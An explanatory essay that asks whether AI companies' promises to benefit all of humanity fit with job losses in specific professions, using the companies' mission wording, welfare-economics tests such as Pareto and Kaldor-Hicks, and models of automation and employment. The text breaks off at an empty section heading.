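# Whether AI companies' mission to benefit all of humanity is compatible with large job losses in particular professions

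## What have AI companies promised humanity?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, each publish a mission statement that names humanity as the intended beneficiary. The same companies are building systems that could take over much of the work people now do for a living, and OpenAI defines its goal as machines that outperform humans at most of that work. A software developer or mathematician who loses work to such a machine is also part of humanity, and may reasonably ask in what sense the company has benefited them.

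Whether large job losses in particular professions contradict a promise to benefit all of humanity depends partly on economics and partly on ethics. This section starts with the wording of the promises, because the companies have not all promised the same thing and OpenAI's promise has changed over the years.

### The present missions

*Our principles* (2026), a statement by chief executive Sam Altman, gives the current mission of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives its purpose on its company page, *Making AI systems you can rely on*. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gives its mission on pages such as *Finding humour in AI*. Its account of the laboratory's history also quotes Google's older mission, which is a useful contrast.

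| Company | Mission or purpose | Named beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity" | All of humanity |
| Anthropic | "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" | Humanity, in the long term |
| Google DeepMind | "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" | Humanity |
| Google | "to organize the world's information and make it universally accessible and useful" | None named |

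Google's mission is to make information available to everybody, which amounts to promising access to a service. If a reference librarian lost work to the search engine but could still use it, Google would have kept its promise. The other three companies have made a larger promise, to benefit people, which means leaving them better off.

A promise to benefit "humanity" could mean benefiting people as a group or benefiting each person. If it means the group, a company can keep the promise even if some people lose, just as a country can grow richer while some of its citizens grow poorer. OpenAI's phrase "all of humanity" makes the group reading harder but doesn't rule it out. Anthropic's phrase "long-term" also leaves room for losses, since humanity could be better off over a century even if one profession has a bad decade.

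The companies' wording is inconsistent, so it would be a mistake to read too much into any single word. Google DeepMind also describes itself as working to ensure that AI "benefits everyone", but on the same page it hopes to improve the lives of "billions of people", which is fewer. Anthropic tells job applicants, in *Shape how AI meets the world*, that its staff are working to make sure powerful AI "goes well for everyone". Yet its list of company values includes the aim to "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run", which is a different goal, because the best total outcome may well leave some people worse off.

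Anthropic's 2021 incorporation papers, quoted by the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), gave its aim as the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replaced this with the long-term benefit of humanity. The company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) suggests that this structure could lead some investors to discount the stock. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the filing for its stock-market listing left the company "wiggle room".

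Anthropic's purpose came mostly from concern about danger. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company was founded because AI's impact might be comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, and because its founders were not confident that this would go well. None of Anthropic's seven published values concerns employment. One comes close unintentionally by asking staff to be good to "users", a term that includes "anyone impacted by the technology we build". A translator whose clients have switched to Claude would therefore be a user, whom staff should treat with generosity and kindness. But this is a rule about conduct, and it would be a stretch to read it as a promise of income.

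### How OpenAI's wording changed

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a US nonprofit has to describe its mission in its tax return every year. The tax authority can use this description to judge whether the organisation still deserves its tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects OpenAI's descriptions from 2016 to 2024.

In the 2016 entry, OpenAI said its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to generate a financial return. It wanted to help the world build safe AI technology, share its plans openly, and ensure that AI's benefits "are as widely and evenly distributed as possible". The last aim bears most directly on professions that lose work to AI.

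In 2018 OpenAI removed the sentence about openness from its mission statement. In 2020 it took out "as a whole". In 2021 it replaced "digital intelligence" with "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and said it aimed to develop and deploy the technology itself, rather than help the world build safe AI. It also changed "most likely to benefit humanity" to "benefits humanity", which stated the benefit as a fact instead of a hope. In 2022 it added the word "safely".

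After all of these edits, the aim of wide and even distribution was still in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, which Altman signed on 13 November 2024. OpenAI removed it in the return for 2024, cutting the whole entry to one sentence stating that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Altman signed that return on 17 November 2025, and the public could see the change that month.

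Most of the commentary was about safety. In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026), Gioino reported that Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, criticized the change, which he took as a signal that OpenAI now ranked profit above the safety of its products. Gioino wrote that "safely" had been in every earlier filing, but the word first appeared in 2022, although the entries before then referred to "safe AI technology". Neither Gioino nor Willison commented on the loss of the distribution clause.

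OpenAI responded, as Gioino quotes it, that the words had changed "to serve the same goal". OpenAI was already using the phrase "all of humanity" in April 2018, when it appeared in the company's Charter and in written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives by Jack Clark (2018), then OpenAI's strategy and communications director. For more than six years OpenAI had one mission on its website and a longer one in its tax returns, until the return for 2024 made the two consistent. The deletion may therefore reflect an effort to standardize the wording more than a change in OpenAI's goals.

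Even so, the longer text contained a standard that the shorter one lacks, because "evenly" concerns how people's shares compare, while "all" covers only who should get something. If everyone on Earth gained a little from AI and a few thousand shareholders gained enormously, OpenAI could claim to have met its present mission, but it could hardly claim to have met the old aim, even allowing for "as possible".

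In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki revived half of the old phrase in *Built for broad benefit*, writing of distributing AI's benefits "as widely as possible" but leaving out "evenly". Their model is the electrification of rural America, and they acknowledge that many of its benefits reached people unevenly while access was spreading. They seem prepared to accept the same of AI, at least for a time. The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025), an advisory panel that OpenAI convened, had already found that the groups it consulted were enthusiastic about the mission but also questioned how it could work in a world where "all" too often "ends up meaning 'some'".

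### Artificial general intelligence and paid work

The other important term in OpenAI's mission is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI defines in its Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Outperforming human workers is therefore part of the mission. If OpenAI had defined AGI by, say, scientific discovery or reasoning tests, job losses would have been a side effect of what it was trying to build.

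OpenAI has also defined AGI in other ways. In a 2023 post, it wrote more loosely of AI systems "generally smarter than humans". For its contract with Microsoft, it needed a definition that a court could apply, because for years Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology that would lapse once AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts press reports that a 2023 agreement tied AGI to the ability to generate about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 the companies gave an expert panel the decision on whether AGI had arrived, and in April 2026 they agreed terms that no longer depended on OpenAI's technical progress. But Willison found the Charter's text unchanged since at least March 2019, and it was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026.

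In a section of the Charter headed "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI also promises to use any influence it gains over how people use AGI for "the benefit of all", and to try not to enable uses that harm humanity or put too much power in a few hands. It adds that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". In 2019, when OpenAI set up its first profit-seeking arm, two of its founders, Brockman and Sutskever, wrote in *The OpenAI Mission* that they wanted the benefits to "accrue to all of humanity". They evidently did not think that growth alone would fulfil the mission, since one of the dangers they listed was an economy "that grows without resulting in improvements to human lives".

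This definition of AGI leaves open how AGI would affect employment, and a few terms help to show why. A *task* is a single piece of work, such as fixing a bug, checking a proof or marking an exam. A *job* is one person's position with an employer, and it usually consists of many tasks. An *occupation* is the set of all jobs with roughly the same tasks, and a profession is an occupation that requires long training. *Displacement* is the loss of a job, or of the chance to enter one, because a machine now does its tasks. If a firm stops hiring graduates for this reason, the people it would have hired are displaced, but they aren't counted in layoffs.

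*Exposure* measures how much of an occupation's work AI could do, or how much of it people already use AI for. It does not measure job losses. If an occupation consists of ten tasks that take equal time, and AI can do six of them, its exposure is 60 percent. That figure alone does not show whether employers will dismiss six workers in ten, keep everyone and get more done, or hire more people because the service has become cheap enough to sell to new customers.

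OpenAI defines AGI as systems that could do most economically valuable work better than people. This is close to a statement about exposure, meaning how much of people's work AI could do. It doesn't specify what the systems would cost, how many employers would adopt them, or what the workers would do next. A company can pursue AGI in this sense without intending any particular number of layoffs, but layoffs are a foreseeable result.

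### Prosperity for everyone, and jobs

In April 2026 Altman set out five principles to guide OpenAI's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Universal prosperity is the closest thing OpenAI has to a current economic promise. It begins, "We want a future where everyone can have an excellent life." Under Altman's plan, OpenAI makes capable, easy-to-use AI and a lot of computing power available to everyone, people find new ways to create value with it, and new science raises the quality of life for all.

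Altman says that spreading the prosperity widely also requires the industry to build enough infrastructure to drive down the cost of AI, and that governments "may need to consider new economic models" so that everyone can take part. OpenAI can itself work on lowering the cost of computing, but the document leaves the task of ensuring that people get a share largely to governments, and says only that they may need to act. The Decoder, in *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, also interpreted the document as being about access, since it describes end users having AGI but doesn't mention a variety of competing providers.

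The principles describe benefit in two different ways. The prosperity principle refers to "everyone", but under empowerment Altman expects AI to be "hugely beneficial on the whole" and accepts a responsibility to minimise harm, including "local harms". He doesn't define a local harm, though the collapse of one profession's income in an otherwise thriving economy seems a fair example. On that reading, OpenAI has committed to keeping such losses small but hasn't committed to preventing them entirely.

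None of the three companies promises that people will keep their present jobs. OpenAI comes closest to addressing the subject. In the 2023 post, it listed job displacement among the questions that "society" would face. It also wrote that it would significantly change its plans for releasing new systems if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. It counted social and economic disruption among the harms, but didn't specify how much disruption would trigger the change. Altman and Pachocki were more reassuring in 2026, writing, "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want." They foresee a lasting human role in "deciding what is worth doing", and they want everyone to have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" of the prosperity. But an economy that is far from fully automated could still have no use for most of its present programmers, and deciding what is worth doing is not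 yet a paid occupation. Google DeepMind lists the power to "transform work" among the technology's attractions.

So a programmer who loses a job to one of these systems can't point to a sentence in which any of the companies promised to protect that job. The programmer has to argue instead that "all of humanity" includes programmers, and that a cheaper chatbot, or a cure that arrives in twenty years, may not make up for losing a career.

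## What would it take to benefit everyone?

That argument depends on how much a promise to benefit all of humanity demands. Suppose 1,000 people each earn $100,000 a year. A new technology raises the yearly income of 990 of them by $1,000. The other 10 all practise one profession, which the technology ruins, and they lose $65,000 a year each. Taken together, the 1,000 people are richer:

990 × $1,000 − 10 × $65,000 = $990,000 − $650,000 = +$340,000

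The winners could also afford to make up the losses. A levy of about $657 on each of the 990 winners would raise the $650,000 needed to restore the 10 to $100,000, and would still leave each winner about $343 ahead.

Whether the technology has "benefited all" of these people depends on what the phrase means.

| Reading | What it requires | The example | Does a ruined profession refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
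| Pareto | Somebody gains and nobody loses | Fails | Yes, unless its members gain as much in other ways |
| Aggregate | Gains add up to more than losses | Passes in dollars | Only if its losses outweigh everyone else's gains |
| Potential (Kaldor-Hicks) | Winners gain enough to compensate losers in full | Passes | Only if the winners couldn't afford to compensate it |
| Access | Everyone can use the technology | Depends on price and availability | No, if its members can use it too |
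| Expectation | Everyone's prospects improve before they know who will lose | Passes in dollars | No, if everyone ran the same risk |
| Lifetime | Each person gains over a whole life | Depends on later changes | Yes, if its members never make up the loss |
| Later generations | People in the future live better | Depends on the future | No |

### If nobody may lose

A *Pareto improvement* leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The example fails this test because 10 people end up worse off, and it would still fail if only one did. Taken literally, a promise to benefit everyone sets an even higher standard, since a Pareto improvement can leave most people no better off.

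Very few economic changes benefit everyone. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, pointed out that ordinary economic reforms change prices, which helps people on one side of a market and hurts those on the other. Caplan, in *Everyone Gains*, calls it a "pretty lie" that everybody gains from any big economic change. The Industrial Revolution hurt traditional craftsmen and the internet hurt travel agents, though Caplan thinks both were great overall. One reader commented on the post that "everyone" just means approximately everyone. People do ordinarily use the word that way, and most may hear a mission statement that way too, but a whole profession whose members all lose for the same reason is harder to overlook than a few unlucky people scattered across an economy.

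On the Pareto reading, which requires that no one end up worse off, OpenAI would break its promise if even one travel agent lost their livelihood to AI, let alone a whole profession. OpenAI could never have kept such a promise, which is a good reason to doubt that it meant the promise this way.

### If the total has to rise

*Aggregate benefit* is total gains minus total losses. In the example, it is $340,000 when measured in dollars. It would be negative only if the 10 people who lose each lost more than $99,000, nearly their whole income.

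A sum in dollars treats $1,000 as equally valuable to everybody, however much they have left. Economists often assume instead that a person's welfare, or *utility*, rises with the logarithm of income. On that assumption, gaining 1 percent means as much to a poor person as to a rich one, and large losses weigh more than in proportion to their size. The sum then looks different:

- Each winner: ln(101,000 ÷ 100,000) ≈ +0.00995
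- Each loser: ln(35,000 ÷ 100,000) ≈ −1.04982
- Everyone: 990 × 0.00995 − 10 × 1.04982 ≈ 9.85 − 10.50 = −0.65

Total income has risen and total welfare has fallen, though the result is close. Welfare would have risen too if the 10 had each lost less than about $62,700. So anyone who reads the promise as being about totals has to specify what they are adding up, such as income or utility. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, the economist Allan Feldman's entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, explains that nobody has found a generally accepted way to measure one person's utility or to put two people's on the same scale.

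A better measure might not be enough. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that any single total can hide who loses, and that large gains to people who are already well off should not cancel out severe losses among people with less. It proposes agreeing on floors and trading off gains and losses only above them. If the floor in the example were an income of $50,000, the technology would fail this test no matter how much the 990 gained.

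### If the winners could compensate the losers

In the 1930s, several economists concluded that they had no scientific basis for comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. Hicks likened the attempt to taking a temperature with an immense number of thermometers, all working on different principles. Without such comparisons, economists seemed unable to recommend any policy that hurt someone.

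Nicholas Kaldor and Hicks each proposed a solution in 1939. Kaldor's example, according to Feldman, was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which harmed landowners but helped people who bought bread. Kaldor argued that an economist need only show that the rest of the community would still be better off after compensating the landowners in full. Whether to actually pay them, he argued, was a political question. A change passes the *Kaldor-Hicks test*, and is also called a potential Pareto improvement, if its winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full, whether or not they do so. In the technology example, a levy of $657 on the $1,000 in gains would cover the losses, so the technology passes.

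AI could make some people better off and no one worse off, a Pareto improvement, if some of the gains went to the workers who would otherwise lose. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which AI raises total output but cuts the wages of the workers it can replace. The wages of people with the skills to build AI rise faster than output. When AI producers compete with one another, a tax on the builders can keep the replaceable workers at their old wage and still leave the builders better off. If one company has a monopoly on AI, taxing its profits alone would not raise enough to compensate the workers at first, because the profits start out smaller than the lost wages.

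In this model people work just as much however heavily the government taxes their wages, so compensating the losers doesn't reduce production. Hicks had warned against assuming this. He thought that almost any compensation would affect production, and that economists should judge a reform and its compensation together. In the 1,000-person example, the winners can afford full compensation only if no more than about 34 cents of each dollar they pay is lost in the transfer. Zerbe and Scott argue in *(Almost) Everybody Wins* that identifying losers, measuring their losses and paying them normally costs enough to wipe out the net gain. If they are right, the winners from many changes that pass the test could not in practice compensate the losers.

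### Objections to the compensation test

In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that the test can approve a change and then approve undoing it. Suppose Adam has two loaves and Eve has one fish, and a change leaves Adam with one loaf and Eve with two fish. Both would rather have one of each than two loaves or two fish.

1. After the change, Eve could give Adam a fish. Adam would have a loaf and a fish, which is better than the original two loaves, and Eve would have one fish, as before. The change passes.
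2. Now consider going back. Adam would again have two loaves and Eve one fish. Adam could give Eve a loaf, and Eve would prefer a loaf and a fish to two fish. Adam would have one loaf, the same as after the change. The reversal passes too.

Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. According to Feldman, Paul Samuelson thought in 1950 that even this was too weak, because a proper comparison would cover every way of dividing the goods in each situation. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* describes how lawyers and philosophers have since used the paradox to question cost-benefit analysis as a whole.

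The paradox is probably a minor problem for AI. In the loaf-and-fish case, the economy gets more of one good and less of another, whereas a productive invention usually lets it have more of one good without giving up any of the other. Zerbe and Scott think reversals are unlikely with ordinary technical change, although a change in the law can easily produce them. The 1,000-person example has no reversal because money is its only good.

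A more serious objection is that hypothetical compensation doesn't help the 10 losers, who still have only $35,000 each. Amartya Sen, whom DeMartino quotes in *Harming Irreparably*, asked, "Even if the gainers could overcompensate the losers, why is that an improvement?" If the winners do pay, the change is a Pareto improvement and the weaker test is unnecessary.

Hicks wrote that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims", but he didn't think that compensation was always due. In a footnote he described the "hard-boiled attitude" that people should have allowed for such risks, and judged this consideration probably decisive for inventions. But it would be hard for someone who trained for a decade before an invention existed to have allowed for that risk.

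Measuring gains and losses in dollars also favours the rich, who can pay more for what they want. The example doesn't show this because everyone in it starts with the same income. Suppose instead that a person earning $1 million would pay $20,000 for some new convenience, and that it would cost $1,500 to each of ten people earning $20,000. The dollar gain exceeds the dollar loss by $5,000, so the change passes the test. With logarithmic utility, the ten lose nearly 40 times as much welfare as the rich person gains. Glick and Lozada, two economists at the University of Utah, argue that every economic definition of an efficiency improvement has this kind of bias. In the case of AI, the bias would count most heavily against low-paid workers, and less against well-paid software developers.

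### If nobody knows who will lose

Suppose the 1,000 people know that the technology is coming but not whose profession it will ruin. Each has a 99 percent chance of gaining $1,000 and a 1 percent chance of losing $65,000, so the expected gain is $990 − $650 = $340. On the expectation reading, the promise is kept because everyone, including the 10 who lose, had a positive expected gain beforehand.

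A cautious person might still refuse to enter the lottery. With logarithmic utility, entering it is about as bad as losing $65 a year for certain. If everyone agreed beforehand to share the gains equally, each person would be certain to get $340, and the objection would disappear.

People often have a good idea who will lose, as Caplan points out. A translator doesn't face the same odds from AI as a plumber. To treat the odds as equal, one has to ask what people would have agreed to before they chose a career, or even before they were born. In a passage quoted by DeMartino, the economist Deirdre McCloskey asks whether a person would rather be born into a society that forbids every innovation that causes anyone a loss, and stays at $3 a day, or one that allows innovation, "perhaps with a social safety net like Norway's", and reaches $137 a day. Almost anyone would pick the second. But that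 is a choice between all innovation and none, and it doesn't settle whether to accept a particular innovation that causes large, predictable losses for some people.

### Winning more often than losing

The lifetime reading applies the same idea to actual lives. Econlib (2009) reports an argument by the economist Robin Hanson that if a society adopts every policy whose benefits exceed its costs, each person will eventually gain more than they lose. The ruin of a profession would then be a loss that its members' other gains eventually outweigh.

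Zerbe and Scott tested this idea with a simulation. In each run, a government carried out up to 100 projects, each worth more than it cost. It charged people according to US income tax brackets and gave the benefits to people chosen at random. After about 20 projects, roughly 90 percent of people had gained overall, and further projects hardly raised that figure. Most of the remaining losers were probably rich, since the top tenth of taxpayers paid about 70 percent of the costs. When everyone paid the same amount, everyone gained overall in most runs. The results were worse when people who had benefited once became more likely to benefit again.

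This is good evidence that a steady policy of accepting worthwhile projects can benefit most people. But the losers in the simulation lost only some tax money, whereas a displaced worker can lose a livelihood. DeMartino notes that A. Mitchell Polinsky, who made a version of the argument in 1972, explicitly assumed that no loss would be large enough to bankrupt anyone. The argument also works only if losses fall more or less at random.

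The 1,000-person example shows how much the size of the loss matters. Suppose a similar change happens every year, its effects last for only that year, and 10 random people lose each time. Over a 40-year career, about a third of people lose at least once. Even a single loss leaves them worse off overall, because 39 gains of $1,000 don't cover a $65,000 loss. It would take about 1,000 such changes for 95 percent of people to come out ahead. The effects of losing a career also last longer than a year, and some people who lose one will die before the later gains arrive.

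### Access and later generations

Altman says OpenAI's goal is to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people ...". If that is what benefiting everyone means, OpenAI's promise is like Google's, and a displaced programmer with a ChatGPT account has received what OpenAI promised, while people who can't afford the service or live where OpenAI doesn't offer it have not. A company can check fairly easily whether it has kept such a promise, but access to a technology doesn't replace the $65,000 a year lost to it.

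Anthropic's phrase "long-term benefit" fits the reading about later generations better. If the technology in the example made the next generation $20,000 a year richer, it would have benefited that generation even if the 10 losers died poor. But some of the 10 may have no children to share in the gain, as Caplan observes of losers in general. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* rejects unlimited trade-offs between generations for much the same reason it rejects them between people. The ruin of a profession today couldn't refute a promise about later generations, and hardly anything else this decade could, so it would be very difficult to hold a company to such a promise.

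### Losing a job and still gaining

Even on the Pareto reading, someone who loses a job isn't necessarily worse off overall, because the same technology may have made other parts of life better or cheaper. If someone's income fell from $100,000 to $35,000 but AI lowered all prices by 20 percent, their income would buy what $43,750 used to. Prices would have to fall by 65 percent to make up for the whole loss. Better medicine could do more, since someone saved by a new drug may well be better off with it on $35,000 than without it on $100,000.

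Economists measure this balance with the *compensating variation*, which Feldman defines as the most money a person could give up after a change and still be as well off as before. It is negative for someone who has lost on balance, and its size is the payment that would make up for the loss. It accounts for *consumer surplus*, the difference between what a thing is worth to its users and what they pay for it, so a free chatbot could raise it considerably.

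To estimate AI's net effect on a displaced programmer, a researcher would need to know what the programmer would have earned over the rest of their career without the technology, and what they will earn now, allowing for time out of work. The researcher would also need to know how the prices of what the programmer buys have changed, how much using AI is worth to them, and any effect on their health. Salaries before and after a layoff provide only a small part of this information.

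Whether AI benefits someone also depends on what it is compared with. A programmer who loses their job to AI but is cured by an AI-designed drug may be better off than in a world without AI, but would be better off still if the drug existed and programming had not been automated. The company can fairly count the cure in its favour if the same general research produced both the drug and the automation. But if it could have developed the drug without automating programming, the cure doesn't make up for the lost job, because the programmer could have been cured and kept the job.

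Money may not make up for some losses. DeMartino criticizes the compensation test for assuming that enough money can make up for any harm, and lists counterexamples, including the loss of self-respect, a place in the community and a valued way of life. A mathematician who cared more about proving theorems than about the salary might not feel compensated however far prices fell.

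## How can an economy gain while one profession shrinks?

The example of the 1,000 people didn't explain what caused the gains and losses. Often both start when a task becomes cheaper to do. Suppose a translator charges $50 an hour and takes 20 hours to translate a technical manual, so each manual costs $1,000, and companies order 100 manuals a year. AI now produces a good first draft for almost nothing, and the translator needs only 10 hours to correct it.

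1. Translators compete for clients, so the price of a manual falls to $500.
2. Buyers save $50,000 a year on the 100 manuals they would have ordered anyway.
3. Some companies order manuals that weren't worth translating at the old price, and orders rise to about 141.
4. Those orders take about 1,410 hours of work, where 100 manuals used to take 2,000. Translators' total income falls from $100,000 to about $70,700.
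5. Buyers have about $29,300 left over. They spend it on other things, which pays other people to work, some of them at tasks that didn't exist before.

The translators have together lost $29,300 a year. The buyers' consumer surplus has risen by about $58,600, which is the $50,000 saving plus the value to them of the extra manuals above the new price. The economy gains even if the displaced translators earn nothing afterwards, and it gains more if they find other work. The buyers could compensate the translators in full and keep half their gain, so the change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, although nothing in the market makes the buyers pay.

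### When cheaper work means more workers

Translators lost work in this example because buyers responded only weakly to the lower price. Economists measure the response with the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. Call it e. Suppose each worker earns a wage w and produces A units a year, and competition keeps the price equal to the cost of labour. Then:

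- Price: p = w ÷ A
- Units sold: Q = k × p^(−e), where k is the size of the market
- Workers needed: L = Q ÷ A = k × w^(−e) × A^(e − 1)

If the wage stays the same, employment is proportional to A^(e − 1), so it doesn't change when e is exactly 1. If productivity doubles and e is 0.5, as in the translation example, employment falls by about 29 percent, because 2^(−0.5) is about 0.71. If e is 1.5, employment rises by about 41 percent, because 2^0.5 is about 1.41.

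Under these assumptions, all the money buyers spend on the product goes to the people who make it. A price cut therefore raises both total spending and the money available for wages if e is above 1, and lowers both if e is below 1.

The formula leaves a lot out. It holds the wage fixed, although some of the loss would come as lower pay. It doesn't distinguish the original workers from newcomers with different skills. It also assumes that buyers get the whole saving. If employers kept the old price, buyers would order no more than before, and a doubling of productivity would halve employment whatever the elasticity. Elasticity can also change as the price falls, because buyers may eventually have as much of the product as they want.

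The formula's most important omission is AI that works with no human involved. The formula assumes that every unit of output needs some human labour, so when e is above 1 it predicts that employment will grow forever as productivity rises. But once AI does the whole job, employment is zero, however much people buy. The table shows how an occupation might go from growing employment to none if AI does each hour's work for a tenth of what a person costs. Wages are constant, and the price and employment both start at 100.

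| Share of the work AI does | Price | Employment, e = 0.5 | Employment, e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 55 | 67 | 123 |
| 80% | 28 | 38 | 135 |
| 95% | 14.5 | 13 | 91 |
| 99% | 10.9 | 3 | 28 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 0 |

If e is 1.5 and AI does four fifths of the occupation's work, the occupation still has 35 percent more jobs than it had before automation. Once AI does 99 percent of the work, nearly three quarters of the original jobs are gone. So employment growth in the early years of automation, in software or any other field, is weak evidence about employment in the later years.

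### Why the last human tasks can pay well

Translators' wages could also rise for a time. Suppose AI drafts manuals for almost nothing, but clients won't publish one until a qualified person has checked it. The number of manuals published then depends on the number of checkers. If a manual used to take a translator 20 hours and checking one takes an hour, each hour of a translator's time now produces 20 times as much, and clients who are short of checkers will bid up their pay.

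Checking has become a *bottleneck*. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) defines work as a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless the amount of that work grows too, or its value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, logistics and advancing science. Other work is *supplementary*, meaning that people value it but the economy can grow without more of it. Hospitality, design and customer support may be supplementary, and Restrepo suspects that academic economics may be too.

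In Restrepo's model, firms eventually automate all essential, or "bottleneck", work, because a growing economy needs ever more of it and the supply of people is limited. Some supplementary work may stay with people because automating it isn't worth the computing power. If mathematics and software matter as much to science as is usually thought, that is a reason to expect heavy investment in automating them.

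People who can do a bottleneck task earn a premium until AI can do it too. Once AI can do every task that their skill is useful for, they have no other work to move to within their field, and no employer will pay them more than the cost of the computing that would replace them. Whether pay drops suddenly depends on what was delaying automation. If it was a shortage of computing power, firms automate the last task only when wages have risen to the cost of the computing, so pay doesn't drop suddenly. If AI couldn't do the task until somebody found a way, pay falls at once. High pay in a partly automated profession may therefore mean only that one part of the work is still too hard for AI.

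The remaining tasks must also be ones that few people can do. *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), cites research by David Autor and Neil Thompson that found wages fell when automation mainly took over workers' most expert tasks. A translator who is left checking translations may prosper, but one who is left pasting finished text into a template would have to compete with almost anyone who can use a computer.

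### Whether there is enough other work

The displaced translators need jobs elsewhere, and the elasticity formula can't show whether there will be any. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, address this by treating all production as a set of tasks. Making a shirt takes designing, spinning, weaving, accounting and selling, among other things, and either people or capital, which includes machines and software, can do each of them. The total that employers pay workers, the *wage bill*, equals the value of production multiplied by labour's share of it. Technology changes the wage bill in several ways:

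- The *displacement effect*: capital takes over tasks from people, which reduces labour's share.
- The *productivity effect*: production gets cheaper and total output grows, which raises demand for people in the tasks they still do.
- The *reinstatement effect*: new tasks appear that people do better than machines, which increases labour's share.
- The *composition effect*: spending moves between industries, which helps workers if the growing industries use more labour than the shrinking ones.

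Suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year and workers get 60 percent, or $60 billion, in wages. Automation cuts their share to 55 percent. If output grows by 5 percent, total wages fall to about $57.8 billion. If it grows by 15 percent, they rise to about $63.3 billion. Output has to grow by about 9 percent to keep total wages at $60 billion, and automation alone doesn't guarantee that much growth.

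Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that "so-so technologies", such as automated customer service, threaten workers more than brilliant ones do. A machine that is barely cheaper than the person it replaces displaces just as many people as a much cheaper one, but it saves little money and so creates little new demand. By the same reasoning, AI that does programmers' work for a small fraction of their high pay should create more work elsewhere than a mediocre chatbot that replaces a call centre, although the programmers would still lose their jobs.

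Nineteenth-century American farming shows the effects working together. Between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-powered reapers and harvesters replaced manual work, labour's share of income in agriculture, then about a third of the economy, fell from 33 to 17 percent. Yet total demand for labour rose, because production shifted towards industry, which used much more labour, and because new factory jobs raised labour's share of industrial income from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890.

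Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimated the effects for the United States since the Second World War. The figures are in percent per year, and the wage bill is per person. The effects that the table omits were small.

| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity effect | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Growth of the wage bill | +2.5 | +1.33 |

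New tasks replaced almost exactly what automation took away in the first period but only half of it in the second, and the shortfall reduced demand for labour by about 10 percent over those 30 years. These estimates are indirect, because Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred displacement from falls in each industry's labour share that changes in wages and the cost of capital couldn't explain. Some of what they count as automation may therefore have had other causes, such as companies gaining market power.

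The study is good evidence that new tasks have kept labour's share up in the past, but that they don't do so automatically. Acemoglu and Restrepo list programming, app development, database design and computer security among the new tasks that computers created. AI can now do much of this work, so economies will need other kinds of new tasks that AI doesn't learn to do soon after people start being paid for them.

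### Ricardo's change of mind

Economists were arguing about this long before computers. The first two editions of David Ricardo's *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* gave readers no reason to doubt that machines were good for everyone. In the third edition, in 1821, he added a chapter withdrawing his opinion that they were good for workers.

His old view was close to the reasoning in the translation example. If a machine let the same workers make four times as many stockings and people bought only twice as many, some stocking makers would lose their jobs. (Half of them would, and if prices fell in proportion, the elasticity of demand would be 0.5.) But their employers would still have capital and would use it to hire people to make something else. He thought there would always be something else to make, and quoted Adam Smith's remark that the stomach limits the desire for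 food, while the desire for furniture, clothes and other conveniences has no certain boundary. He therefore expected workers to earn as much as before and pay less for everything they bought.

In the new chapter, Ricardo wrote that replacing labour with machinery is "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers". He imagined an employer with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 to spend on labour. The workers produce £15,000 of food and other necessities a year, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the employer has half of them build a machine instead, so they produce a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 of necessities. After taking the usual £2,000 profit, the employer has £5,500 to spend on labour the following year, less than half the original £13,000.

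Ricardo's arithmetic depends on the old assumption that employers pay wages out of a stock of goods produced beforehand, and on the machine arriving all at once. He admitted that real inventions come gradually, and wrote that cheaper goods would let employers save more and eventually hire more people. He still opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would then go abroad and take all of its demand for labour with it. He concluded that an invention can be profitable for its owner while workers as a class lose, and that workers who thought so were not prejudiced or mistaken.

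Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning From Ricardo and Thompson*, think the textile industry probably changed David Ricardo's mind about whether machinery helps workers. Cotton became one of Britain's largest industries, but its weavers' real wages didn't rise for decades. In their view, automation raises wages only when it comes with new tasks or enough hiring in related industries, and even then workers need the power to press for a share.

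### When a whole class of workers loses

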